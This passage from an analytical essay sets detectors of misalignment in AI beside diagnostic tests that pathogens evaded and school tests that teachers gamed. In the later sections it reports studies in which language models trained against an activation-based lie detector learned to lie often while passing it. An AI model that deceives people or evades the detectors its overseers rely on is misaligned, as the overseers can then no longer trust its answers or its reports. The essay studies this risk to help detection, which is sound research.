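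To learn how the deletion had spread, Feleke and colleagues examined the DNA beside it. Parasites exchange pieces of chromosome when they reproduce, so an old mutation has different neighbouring DNA in different parasites. If a mutation has spread quickly from one recent ancestor, its carriers still share a long identical stretch. Geneticists call this rapid spread a selective sweep and look for it by estimating the chance that two randomly chosen carriers have identical DNA out to a given distance from the mutation. For the pfhrp2 deletion, this chance was still about 97% across the 28,000 bases the team analysed. For the pfhrp3 deletion, it quickly fell below 50% with distance. The pfhrp2 deletion therefore seems to have spread recently from a single origin, while the pfhrp3 deletion is older, arose several times, or both.

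Feleke and colleagues infer that testing and treatment drove the recent spread of the pfhrp2 deletion. The deletion makes HRP2 tests fail, especially in parasites that have already lost pfhrp3, and treatment often depended on those tests in the country where it seems to have spread. Their explanation is plausible, but the sweep shows only that something favoured the deletion or a gene near it. The study sampled people over a single season, so it could not show the deletion becoming more common as testing increased.

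Some of the evidence also points to other causes. Parasites that have lost only pfhrp3 should still test positive, so evading the test can't explain why they became common. In South America, parasites without one or both genes are common even though doctors there have never routinely relied on rapid tests to decide on treatment. Feleke and colleagues suggest that these parasites may cause milder illness, so that fewer people seek treatment, or may do better where malaria is rare. The parasites may also pass more easily between people and mosquitoes, though the researchers knew of no study that had tested this.

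### Later evidence on malaria

Woldearegai, Krüger and colleagues tested blood samples collected before HRP2 tests were in wide use (*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009*, 2025). Of 74 usable samples, two lacked both genes, 21 lacked only pfhrp3 and none lacked only pfhrp2. So the deletions, like methicillin resistance, existed before there was much selection for them. The results also fit Feleke and colleagues' proposal that pfhrp3 deletions became common first. They are weaker evidence of how much the pfhrp2 deletion has spread since, because with two cases in 74 the true share could have been anywhere from about 0.3% to 9%, and the samples came from other parts of Ethiopia.

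Watson, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2*, fitted a model of malaria transmission to surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia. They estimated that, leaving aside any advantage in avoiding treatment, parasites without pfhrp2 contribute 96.4% as much to new infections each day as ordinary parasites do. Missed diagnoses could easily outweigh that small disadvantage. But the model assumes that missed diagnoses favour the deletion, so its fit to the data shows that this explanation could work but doesn't rule out the others.

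The model predicts that the deletion will spread fastest where malaria is less common. One likely reason is that people there seldom carry two strains at once. Where malaria is very common, a parasite without pfhrp2 often shares its host with an ordinary parasite. The ordinary one triggers the test, and the treatment then kills both.

In a survey of Tanzanian villagers who had no symptoms, deletions of either gene were more frequent where transmission was low, as the model predicts, though the low-transmission group was small. Mazigo, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic challenges of histidine-rich protein 2-based rapid diagnostic tests*, examined both genes in 787 infections. They found deletions in 17 of the 42 infections from low-transmission villages (40%) and 76 of the 745 from high-transmission villages (10%). They report the opposite pattern, 2.2% and 9.7%, because they divided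 both counts by all 787 infections.

Only 19 of the 787 infections (2.4%) lacked both genes. The rapid test missed all 19, but it missed 205 infections in total, so more than 90% of the misses had another cause. Many were probably due to a low number of parasites in the blood. Mazigo and colleagues conclude that HRP2 tests still work well enough in Tanzania. That seems reasonable for now, though a single survey can't show whether the deletions are becoming more common.

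The World Health Organization (WHO) advises countries to stop relying on HRP2 tests alone once deletions cause them to miss more than 5% of the falciparum cases that come to clinics. Tigray and Amhara were well above this level, and Gambella was below it. A threshold makes sense because tests for LDH, the alternative, are less sensitive, so a country that switched at the first sign of a deletion might miss more infections than before. Eritrea, Djibouti and Ethiopia have all changed their policy.

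The 5% threshold is based on harm to patients, and selection may begin long before a country reaches it. Watson and colleagues class a region as high risk if missed cases would rise from 1% to 5% within six years. Health authorities can't tell from HRP2 results alone how close they are to the threshold, because the infections the test misses are recorded as negative. They need surveys that use a second kind of test, and by the start of 2023 researchers had done these in only 22 African countries.

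### A new strain of chlamydia in Sweden

*Chlamydia trachomatis* causes a common sexually transmitted infection that often has no symptoms, so doctors depend heavily on tests to find it. Most strains carry several copies of a plasmid in each cell, which makes the plasmid a convenient target because several copies of a sequence are easier to detect than one. Two widely used tests, from Abbott and Roche, each detected a single target in the same part of the plasmid. In one strain, a deletion of 377 base pairs had removed both targets.

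In 2006, recorded chlamydia cases in Halland, a county on Sweden's west coast, unexpectedly fell by 25%. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* (Steensels, Vankeerberghen and De Beenhouwer, 2013) reports that two researchers, Ripa and Nilsson, then ran the usual Abbott test alongside another that detects a gene on the chromosome, and 13% of the samples were positive only on the other test. The fall in recorded cases had led them to a strain that the Abbott test could not detect.

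Some Swedish counties used a test from Becton Dickinson instead of the Abbott and Roche tests. It has a different target on the plasmid and does detect the new strain. Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008) could therefore compare counties by the test they used in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*. The table gives the share of tests that were positive in the first half of each year, before laboratories began to change their methods, and the new strain's share of cases in the 12 counties where the researchers measured it.

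| Test used | Positive, 2004 | Positive, 2005 | Positive, 2006 | New strain's share of cases, late 2006 to early 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 20% to 64% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 7% to 19% |

The two groups of counties started with almost the same share of positive tests. Over the next two years, that share fell in the Abbott and Roche counties and hardly changed in the others. The new strain was spreading unnoticed in the Abbott and Roche counties, and in some places in the county of Dalarna it made up 78% of cases. Someone who saw only the shares of positive tests might have concluded that these counties were controlling chlamydia better, and might even have recommended that other counties copy them.

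Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that Swedish laboratories missed about 8,000 cases in 2006. Once laboratories changed their methods, recorded cases rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007, according to *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis*, a study of patients at a Stockholm clinic. Much of this 45% increase came from newly detectable infections, but chlamydia had already been increasing for years.

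The new strain also reached the counties with a working test, presumably because people have partners in other counties. The Becton Dickinson test detected it, so patients could get treatment. But a positive result did not show that the strain was unusual, so those counties had no reason to warn anyone.

Herrmann and colleagues could not tell whether missed diagnoses were the strain's only advantage, because its share in Dalarna seemed too high for missed diagnoses alone to explain. Later evidence suggests that they were at least its main advantage. *The Swedish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis* (2011) reports that the strain did as well as ordinary chlamydia in the laboratory, but no better. It attributes the rapid spread to missed diagnoses and to the strain's arrival in a group of people who often pass on infections.

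The strain's decline after the tests changed is more convincing evidence. In 2008, Abbott and Roche each released a version of their test with a second target. By 2015, the new strain had fallen to around 5% of cases in both groups of counties. This is what we would expect if it owed its advantage to the old tests and had a small disadvantage without them. In a transmission model fitted to the Swedish data, that disadvantage is about 5% if the strain passed on less easily, or 17% if its infections were shorter. Laboratory work had found no such disadvantage. The malaria studies have no comparable evidence that the deletion becomes less common when a country changes its tests.

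### A weak signal in Finland

In early 2019, a patient in the Finnish city of Turku tested negative for chlamydia several times, even though their partner had tested positive elsewhere. A test for several infections then gave a clear positive. Rantakokko-Jalava, Hokynar and colleagues (2019) investigated with a third test, which had a different target, and reported the results in *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test*. Over three weeks in March, 15 of the 98 chlamydia cases they found were positive only on that third test. The clinic had called back four of these 15 patients because of suspicious earlier results.

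Researchers in Sweden had reason to investigate because the number of cases was falling. In Turku, the percentage of positive tests, which laboratories traditionally watch to check that a test still works, had not fallen. The new strain may have been too rare to affect it, or other changes may have hidden the effect.

The failing test still produced a weak signal for the infections it missed. Most samples without chlamydia gave readings below 10, while the missed cases usually gave readings between about 20 and 50. The machine generally classed these as negative, because a clear positive required a reading of at least 100. When the laboratory in Turku retested 15 samples with readings from 20 to 84, 13 were positive. The readings would have helped to identify the problem sooner, but the machine's automatic verdicts left them out.

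All ten samples that the researchers sequenced had the same single-letter change in a gene for ribosomal RNA. The researchers thought this change was the likely cause but had not yet proved it.

### Lessons for misalignment detectors

*The Nature and Extent of Plasmid Variation in Chlamydia trachomatis* (Jones, Hadfield and colleagues, 2020) calls the original choice of chlamydia target "somewhat arbitrary". It advises test designers to choose parts of the DNA that the organism needs, because it is less likely to lose them. The choice of HRP2 was more considered, since it is easy to detect, but the parasite doesn't need it. The Finnish case suggests that even a necessary target can change enough to evade a test. Bacteria need ribosomal RNA to make proteins, but a change to one letter of it may have been enough.

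A misalignment detector has the same weakness if it relies on something that a model could lose without otherwise changing its behaviour. For example, a developer might search a model's chain of thought for stated plans to cheat on a task. If the model can cheat just as well without writing the plan down, the detector relies on text that isn't necessary for cheating. It may still work well for as long as the model keeps writing such plans down, as the HRP2 test did for years in Ethiopia and still does in much of Africa.

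Developers should also be careful about treating fewer detections as progress. If infections rise by 10% while an undetectable strain grows from nothing to 30% of cases, the recorded number falls to 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77 of what it was. The disease seems to have declined by 23%, although it has become more common. A fall in detected misbehaviour from one model to the next could be misleading in the same way. A steady figure would not prove that the detector still works either, as the laboratory in Turku found.

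In all three countries, researchers discovered or confirmed the failure with a second test that had a different target. Repeating the first test would not have helped, because the undetected strains lacked its target. The second tests were also informative because few doctors had used them to decide on treatment, so these strains had gained little or nothing by evading them. A second misalignment detector would lose this advantage if the developer trained against it too.

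These cases apply only partly to AI, because the pathogens spread over several years through thousands of hosts, each of whom could infect others, whereas a model in training has no hosts.

The researchers also had a reliable way to settle disagreements between tests. In Ethiopia, the LDH test alone would have exaggerated the problem, because 48 of the 176 suspicious samples still seemed to contain pfhrp2 when tested genetically. The researchers could check those results by sequencing the parasites' DNA. Developers may have no comparable check when two misalignment detectors disagree.

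## Whether training an AI against a detector resembles breeding resistance

A developer who trains a model against a detector tests it thousands of times, and each result changes how the model behaves next. Unlike bacteria, the model has no offspring and doesn't compete with others for food or hosts. Whether evasion builds up in the model as resistance does in bacteria depends on how training changes its behavior.

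### Computed changes and random ones

Antibiotics mostly select among mutations that bacteria already have, and those mutations arise whether or not they help.

Gradient descent works on a single model and computes which way to move each weight. If the loss includes the detector's score and the gradient of that score can be computed, every step can lower the score directly. In this respect, training is closer to the theory that Luria and Delbrück rejected for their bacteria, in which exposure itself causes the protective change.

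Reinforcement learning is more like evolution, because the model's answers vary at random and the rewards select among them. Training can't reinforce an answer that the model never writes. But the update still moves all the weights in a computed direction, so it also affects how the model answers other questions.

Training an AI against a detector and breeding resistance are mathematically similar under some simplifying assumptions. If the members of a population differ only by tiny random mutations, and the fitter ones reproduce more, the population moves on average in the direction of the fitness gradient. People disagree about how much this tells us, since real mutations can be large and real populations contain many competing variants.

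### The conditions for resistance, applied to training

Resistance can develop only if some variants survive the treatment. A language model can write many different false answers, and an imperfect detector will miss some of them, so the equivalent of resistant variants probably exists from the start. The more the model explores during training, the more of these answers it will try. A model that writes new answers throughout training will therefore try more of them than one that learns from a fixed list.

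For resistance to spread, the treatment must also favour resistant variants. A bacterium can survive an antibiotic only by withstanding or avoiding it, but a model can pass a lie detector either by evading it or by becoming honest. Penalising caught lies makes both honest answers and undetected lies more common, and does not by itself favour one over the other, but the rest of the reward may. If the people who compare answers prefer a pleasant falsehood to an unpleasant truth, undetected lies will earn more reward than honest answers. False positives also favour undetected lies because they penalise honest answers.

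Bacteria pass resistance to their descendants. A model in training keeps the changes from each update, so the closest equivalent to inheritance is whether a change that helps it evade the detector on one question also helps on others. Reinforcing a lie that got past the detector by chance will do little to help on the next question, but if the undetected lies share a feature, training can make that feature more likely in all the model's answers.

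Training easily provides the repeated exposure that resistance requires, since it may involve thousands of updates against the same detector. But developers can undo those updates by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, whereas a doctor can't return a patient's bacteria to an earlier state. Restarting helps only if the developers notice the problem and have another test to identify a checkpoint from before it arose. Repeating the same training with the same detector will probably produce a similar result.

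Resistance also spreads more slowly if it otherwise makes bacteria or insects less likely to survive and reproduce, or if susceptible ones keep arriving from elsewhere. Evasion might reduce a model's reward by making its answers less useful, but it might not. No untreated models arrive during training, but developers can achieve something similar by penalising the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, which pulls it back towards behaviour that the detector did not shape.

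Training can therefore meet all the conditions, but it doesn't have to. Much depends on the other rewards and on whether the model can learn which lies the detector misses. MacDermott expected a penalty to turn a failing model into the nearest one that passes, and in some cases the nearest one could be honest.

### The dispute over evolution as a guide to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to make a broader argument about AI. They point out that natural selection favoured humans who had more descendants, yet people happily use contraception, and they conclude that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want something else. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who develop modern AI are in the position of natural selection, not that of an engineer designing a machine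 from first principles. It predicts that AI systems will acquire strange drives as a result.

One reply is that training is more like selective breeding. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose the training data and the rewards, and breeders have produced dogs that are friendly to people. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI, an optimist says that training should work better than breeding because developers can specify the output they want in billions of examples, while natural selection only affects which genes spread. A pessimist replies that breeding sometimes goes wrong. When people selected insects for small populations, they got insects that ate larvae instead of insects that bred less. When they selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours less productive.

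The optimist accepts these examples but thinks a breeder who had considered the selection pressures carefully could have predicted them. That may be true, but the examples are still relevant to detectors. The hens scored well on the breeder's measure by bullying, which the breeder didn't want, because it was easier than laying more eggs. The success with dogs is less relevant to hidden misalignment. People live with their dogs and soon find out which ones bite, so they can select on the behaviour they care about.

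Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a different objection. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesised point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly improve and its alignment fails to keep up. People who expect one often cite the rapid rise of human abilities after a long period of slow evolution. Pope answers that this rise happened for reasons specific to evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die, and natural selection only slightly changes the genes of the next generation. A version of the essay titled *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* explains that developers don't train AI this way, which would mean running billions of steps of learning from scratch, making one small adjustment to the learning process, and then deleting everything the model learned.

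Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which prompted a reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, that calls part of the essay misleading about evolutionary history. Even if Pope is right, his argument is about sudden gains in ability and doesn't settle whether training against a detector produces evasion. Experiments are a better guide to that question than either analogy. The difference he describes, that each update continues from the last one, could make both evasion and honesty build up faster in a model than in an animal population.

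### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of the two changes training would produce. They used language models to write about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicted the background information. In one example, a company's finance chief asks the company's AI system whether anything unusual has happened with its recommendations. The system's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. One answer admits this and the other denies it.

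The experiment models a developer who uses two kinds of labellers to compare answers. Cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless they know it is a lie, while expensive labellers recognise lies and prefer the truth. The detector decides which answers go to the expensive labellers. Cundy and Gleave simulated this with a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, then drew each preference at random with probabilities based on these rewards. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time. They report that a detected lie did so 5% of the time, but their formula gives 12%.

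Cundy and Gleave mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with eight billion weights. Their detector was a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They could vary the true positive rate from about 35% to 99.8% by moving the classifier's cut-off, with more false positives at the higher rates.

They trained a reward model on the simulated preferences and then trained the Llama model in two ways. In on-policy training, the model wrote eight new answers to each question, and the updates favoured the answers the reward model scored highest. In off-policy training, it learned only from the existing pairs of answers. GPT-4o then judged how often each trained model lied when answering new questions. In a separate check, its judgments agreed with people's 91% of the time. The table gives the results for three of the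 trained models on 100 questions.

| Training method | True positive rate of the detector | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

In on-policy training, the share of lies rose sharply to more than 85% once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 75%. Elsewhere, Cundy and Gleave put this threshold at about 70% or 60%, so its exact position is uncertain. In off-policy training, the share of lies stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates and rose gradually as the detector got worse.

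The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, so the models that lied in 8% and 15% of theirs were more honest than the original. An earlier stage of finetuning may account for some of the improvement.

The model that lied 93% of the time had learned to evade the detector, but not completely. Almost all its answers scored below the cut-off used in training, yet many scored well above truthful answers. A lower cut-off would have caught many of these lies but produced more false positives. The chlamydia test in Turku similarly gave a weak signal for the infections it missed.

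### Why lying paid

A simple calculation suggests that the models should have stopped lying. If a detector catches lies at random with probability t, a lie earns on average:

average reward for a lie = t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so lying has a higher expected reward only if 2 − 3t is greater than 1, where t is the detector's true positive rate. That requires t to be below one third. At a rate of 75%, the average reward for a lie is −0.25. Yet at about that rate, on-policy training began to produce models that lied most of the time.

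Training selected for lies that the detector misses. If a model's lies go undetected with probability q, their average reward is 3q − 1, which exceeds the reward for telling the truth when q is above two thirds. A detector with a true positive rate of 75% misses only a quarter of the lies in the original data, so lying is rewarded more than honesty only if training finds lies that pass more than two thirds of the time. Training found such lies, and they nearly always passed the detector used in training.

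An invented example shows how this can happen. A model starts out answering truthfully 78% of the time, and the detector catches three quarters of its lies. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Truthful answers | Detected lies | Undetected lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 82% | 2.3% | 15.7% |
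| 2 | 66% | 0.3% | 34% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.02% | 59% |
| 4 | 21% | under 0.01% | 79% |
| 5 | 9% | under 0.01% | 91% |

In the first round, truthful answers and undetected lies both become more common because they replace detected lies. After that, undetected lies gradually replace truthful answers. A developer who counted only detected lies would see them almost disappear within two rounds and could easily think the training had worked.

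The example assumes that training can affect the lies that pass differently from the ones that don't. If it instead affects all lies equally, they earn −0.25 on average, and the ratio of lies to truthful answers falls by a factor of about 3.5 each round. After five rounds with the same detector, only about 0.05% of answers are lies.

Much of the difference between the two training methods probably comes from how much feedback the model gets. In on-policy training, it tries eight answers to the same question and learns which ones score well. In off-policy training, it sees only one truthful and one false answer per question. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model trained off-policy may be largely unable to learn to tailor its answers to the detector.

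The example does not explain why accurate detectors produced honest models. With a true positive rate of 95%, undetected lies would start at 1.1% of answers and still take over, less than two rounds later. In the experiment, they apparently became too rare to learn from. At 95%, the detector misses only about 3,000 of the roughly 65,000 lies, which may be too few to train the reward model to distinguish them from the rest. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more precise information about the rewards, on-policy training continued to produce deceptive models at higher true positive rates than before. They were not sure that the rarity of undetected lies was the whole explanation, because the share of lies changed more abruptly than the reward model's accuracy did.

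An accurate detector may therefore work like a Bt crop with a high dose of toxin, by leaving very few survivors. If so, its success depends on how quickly the reward model learns. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples, which could allow evasion even with detectors accurate enough for small models.

### Staying close to a reference model

Cundy and Gleave's on-policy training also penalised the model for moving away from a reference model, a copy saved before this stage of training. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from the reference model's, and on a coefficient β that the developer chooses. If training finds the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty, then:

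odds of an undetected lie to the truth = odds in the reference model × e^((2 − 1) ÷ β)

An undetected lie earns a reward of 2 and the truth earns 1. Training multiplies the odds of an undetected lie relative to the truth by about 2.7 when the penalty is strong (β = 1) and by about 22,000 when it is weak (β = 0.1). If the reference model tells one undetected lie for every 1,000 truthful answers, the trained model tells about three per 1,000 under the strong penalty and about 22 for every truthful answer under the weak one. The experiment's rewards came from a reward model with its own scale, so we can't use these numbers to predict its results, only to illustrate how much the penalty could matter.

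The results followed this pattern when the detector had a true positive rate of about 70%. With a weak penalty, about 90% of the answers were undetected lies, and the share of lies fell towards zero as the penalty grew. The penalty mattered much less at a true positive rate of about 90%, and it made no significant difference in off-policy training.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of the most advanced models will want such a strong penalty, because recent methods for training reasoning models use weaker and weaker ones. A strong penalty also holds back useful behaviour that the reference model lacks.

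### Larger models and unfamiliar data

It was unclear how larger models would change these results. Lies are easier to detect from larger models' activations, but larger reward models may learn the labellers' preference for undetected lies more accurately. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the on-policy method on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion.

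When the detector had a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The downward trend was clear at true positive rates of 80% and above but less certain at lower rates, partly because the researchers had only one run of the largest model at those rates.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured undetected lies in every model with the same fixed cut-off, which flags fewer answers than the detector used in training. This is one reason 14% of answers could be undetected lies even though the training detector catches 99% of lies: it might have caught some of the lies in the 14%. The figure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how many lies got past the training detector. It does show that the largest model still lied fairly often.

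When the true positive rate was 80% or lower, larger reward models learned a stronger preference for undetected lies. The trained models still lied less, apparently because the larger reference models were more honest to begin with. In 12 of 14 sets of runs, the reference model's honesty and the reward model's preference had effects of similar size on the final result. This agrees with the KL penalty formula, in which the final odds of an undetected lie are proportional to the odds in the reference model.

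The main problem was that the detector produced more false positives when its training data differed from the data used to train the model. At a true positive rate of 90%, a detector trained on the same kind of data flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried detectors trained on other sets of true and false statements. These flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest answers for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. With 60,000 honest answers, the number sent to expensive labellers by mistake would rise from 180 to as many as 8,400 for Llama, and from about 1,100 to as many as 40,000 for Qwen.

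A similar problem arose when they trained the detector on text from other models and then applied it to the model's own answers. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the honest answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

False positives could plausibly encourage lying too, though the evidence is weak. In a cheaper version of the method, every flagged answer gets a reward of −1 without anyone checking it. If the false positive rate is f, a truthful answer then gets an average reward of 1 − 2f, which is zero when f is 50%. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs of this version, lies became more common again at true positive rates above 90%, where there were many false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such effect, even with false positive rates of up to about 50%.

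Both studies also made the detector's job easier than it might be in practice. The lie always contradicted information in the conversation, and every comparison was between a truthful answer and a lie. Neither study tested models that reason at length before answering. Both used the detector only to choose labels, so the results may not apply to methods that put its score directly into the reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite work in which doing so led to evasion unless the KL penalty was strong enough. Cundy and Gleave cite a study in which a penalty based on a sycophancy detector reduced sycophancy.

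### Selection from one model to the next

Developers can also select for evasion without training a model against a detector. A new model usually reuses data, code and training methods from earlier ones. Developers tend to keep what went into the models that passed their tests and change what went into the models that failed. Over several generations, developers' methods may drift towards whatever passes the tests.

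This slower process resembles evolution more closely than gradient descent does, because training recipes vary, some fail, and developers copy the ones that succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI developers to natural selection seems more accurate for this process than for a single training run.

Even so, the process favours evasion over honesty only if honest models fail the test more often than evasive ones. Suppose that 10% of honest models and 2% of evasive models fail, and that each recipe that passes is equally likely to be used again. Each generation then multiplies the odds of an evasive recipe to an honest one by 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09. After ten generations, the odds are about 2.3 times as high as at the start. If half of the honest models fail instead of 10%, they are more than 800 times as high. A detector that worked well on one generation of models could become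 this unreliable on later generations that differ enough from the models it was built for.

These figures assume that developers try many recipes, but large models are expensive and a company may train only a few. In small populations, a trait can become common by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Similarly, if a company tries three recipes and one happens to pass, later models may inherit all of that recipe's features, including those that didn't help it pass.

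Unlike natural selection, developers can also investigate why a model passed the detector, remove a suspicious part of its training and replace the detector. This makes the slow selection of models that evade the detector easier to interrupt than the spread of resistance, provided that developers have evidence besides the detector's results.

A detector can also stop working when nobody has selected against it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study in which researchers trained four models with rewards for verifiably correct results. The training never used the detector, a simple classifier that read the models' activations. Afterwards, on unfamiliar kinds of data, the detector scored a deceptive example above an honest one only 37.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The result varied a lot, but it shows that a failing detector is not proof that a model has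 learned to evade it. Malaria researchers had a similar difficulty with the pfhrp3 deletion, which became common even though it usually doesn't hide the parasite from tests.

### Feedback on antibiotic resistance and on AI

*Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) compares early efforts to prevent antibiotic resistance with efforts to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The case study, written for the research group AI Impacts, considers how early people acted, how new the problem was, how much scientists worried about it, how hard it was to predict, and how much feedback people got on their efforts.

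Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin could make their microbes resistant. Stewart estimates that this was at least 20 years before resistance became an urgent and widespread problem. The experts the British government consulted in 1947 all agreed that unrestricted sale would be dangerous. AI experts are more divided. In a 2022 survey, 18% of machine learning experts thought AI alignment was either not a real problem or not an important one.

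Researchers also got quick feedback on resistance in the laboratory. They first saw penicillin-resistant infections in patients in 1942, and they showed that same year that bacteria could become resistant after repeated exposure to the drug. Feedback from outside the laboratory was much slower. Stewart found no studies from before 1957 that measured resistance outside hospitals. Britain allowed farmers to put antibiotics in animal feed in 1953, and a government report did not recommend a partial ban until 1969. Stewart thinks this was still fast enough to avoid the worst outcomes, because resistance spread slowly.

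The case study concludes that people working on resistance had much better feedback than people working on AI risk have. It also says the comparison depends partly on how quickly AI develops, which it doesn't try to predict. If AI systems change greatly within a year or two, developers can't rely on feedback that takes 16 years to arrive.

The lie-detector experiments have since given AI researchers something like those early laboratory studies. Cundy and Gleave knew which answers in their data were lies, so they could change the detector or the training method and measure the effect on honesty. Feedback from models in ordinary use is harder to get. A patient usually stays ill when an antibiotic fails, so the doctor can try another drug, but developers may see nothing wrong with a model that evades a misalignment detector until it does harm that they can trace to the model.

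## School tests, Campbell's law and models that know they are tested

Teachers can respond to a test in advance, which molecules and bacteria can't. They know roughly what an exam will be like before their pupils sit it, and if their school's reputation or their own job depends on the results, they can change how they teach.

The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law covers only the measure, which stops being informative. Campbell added that the activity being measured may also get worse.

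One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a police department solves. Officers could raise it by not recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including some he may not have committed. The burglar who confessed to the most crimes could then get the lightest punishment, so the use of the indicator had distorted sentencing as well as the statistics.

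Another example came from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach struggling pupils and paid them according to each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the test. Campbell thought tests may be good indicators of achievement when teachers aim for general competence, but lose this value when the scores become the goal. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Economists later modeled the problem, and education researchers measured it.

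### Rewarding one task out of several

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player who earns a bonus for home runs and so tries to hit them when he shouldn't.

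A simplified version shows how this could work in a school. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week and divides them between topics that the test covers and topics that it doesn't. Learning in each part grows with the square root of the hours, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The teacher cares equally about both parts, and a bonus adds an extra weight w to the tested one:

teacher's aim = (1 + w) × √(tested hours) + √(untested hours)

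The teacher does best when one more hour would add the same amount to either part, which happens when:

tested hours ÷ untested hours = (1 + w)²

| Weight of the bonus (w) | Tested hours | Untested hours | Tested learning | Untested learning | Total learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With a bonus weight of 1, tested learning rises by 26% while total learning falls by 5%. An official who saw only the test scores would think the bonus had worked and might double it.

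Total learning doesn't have to fall, because a bonus may also persuade the teacher to work longer. In this example, anything over about 11 hours a week would make up for the loss. The bonus would also do little harm if the untested topics didn't matter much. We therefore can't tell from the model whether rewarding test scores is a good idea, because that depends on how much extra effort the reward produces and how much people value what the test leaves out.

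### An old test given again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor, urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial test until 1986 and switched to another in 1987. People there felt that a lot depended on the results. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

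The scores are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is typical of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. When the district changed tests, the median fell to 3.7, then recovered to 4.3 by 1990. But when pupils took the old test again in 1990, the median school scored only 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. After an adjustment to make the two tests' norms equally recent, that score was 3.7, six months lower than on the new test.

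So the median school scored about 3.7 on an unfamiliar test in 1987 and again in 1990. The two tests' scales differ, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that pupils improved little in mathematics while the official score rose by more than half a school year.

Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another group of pupils a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions but the same design. These pupils scored within one month, or two percentile points, of their official results. Low motivation therefore can't explain much of the gap, and neither can drilling pupils on the exact questions in the official version. The share of pupils from ethnic minorities had changed in some schools, but hardly at all on average.

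The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as the district's but asked about it in other ways, including open-ended questions. Since those questions might be harder, they first calibrated the test in two other districts. In mathematics, pupils still scored seven months and 15 percentile points lower than on the official test. In reading, the gap was about half as large.

The results for reading were generally less consistent. About 750 pupils took both the old and the current commercial tests in 1990. In mathematics, the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on the current test and the 51st on the old one. In reading, the median pupil was at the 42nd and 38th percentiles, with no difference in grade equivalents. Schools also varied widely. In mathematics, one school scored more than three years lower on the old test, while five of the 36 did slightly better on it.

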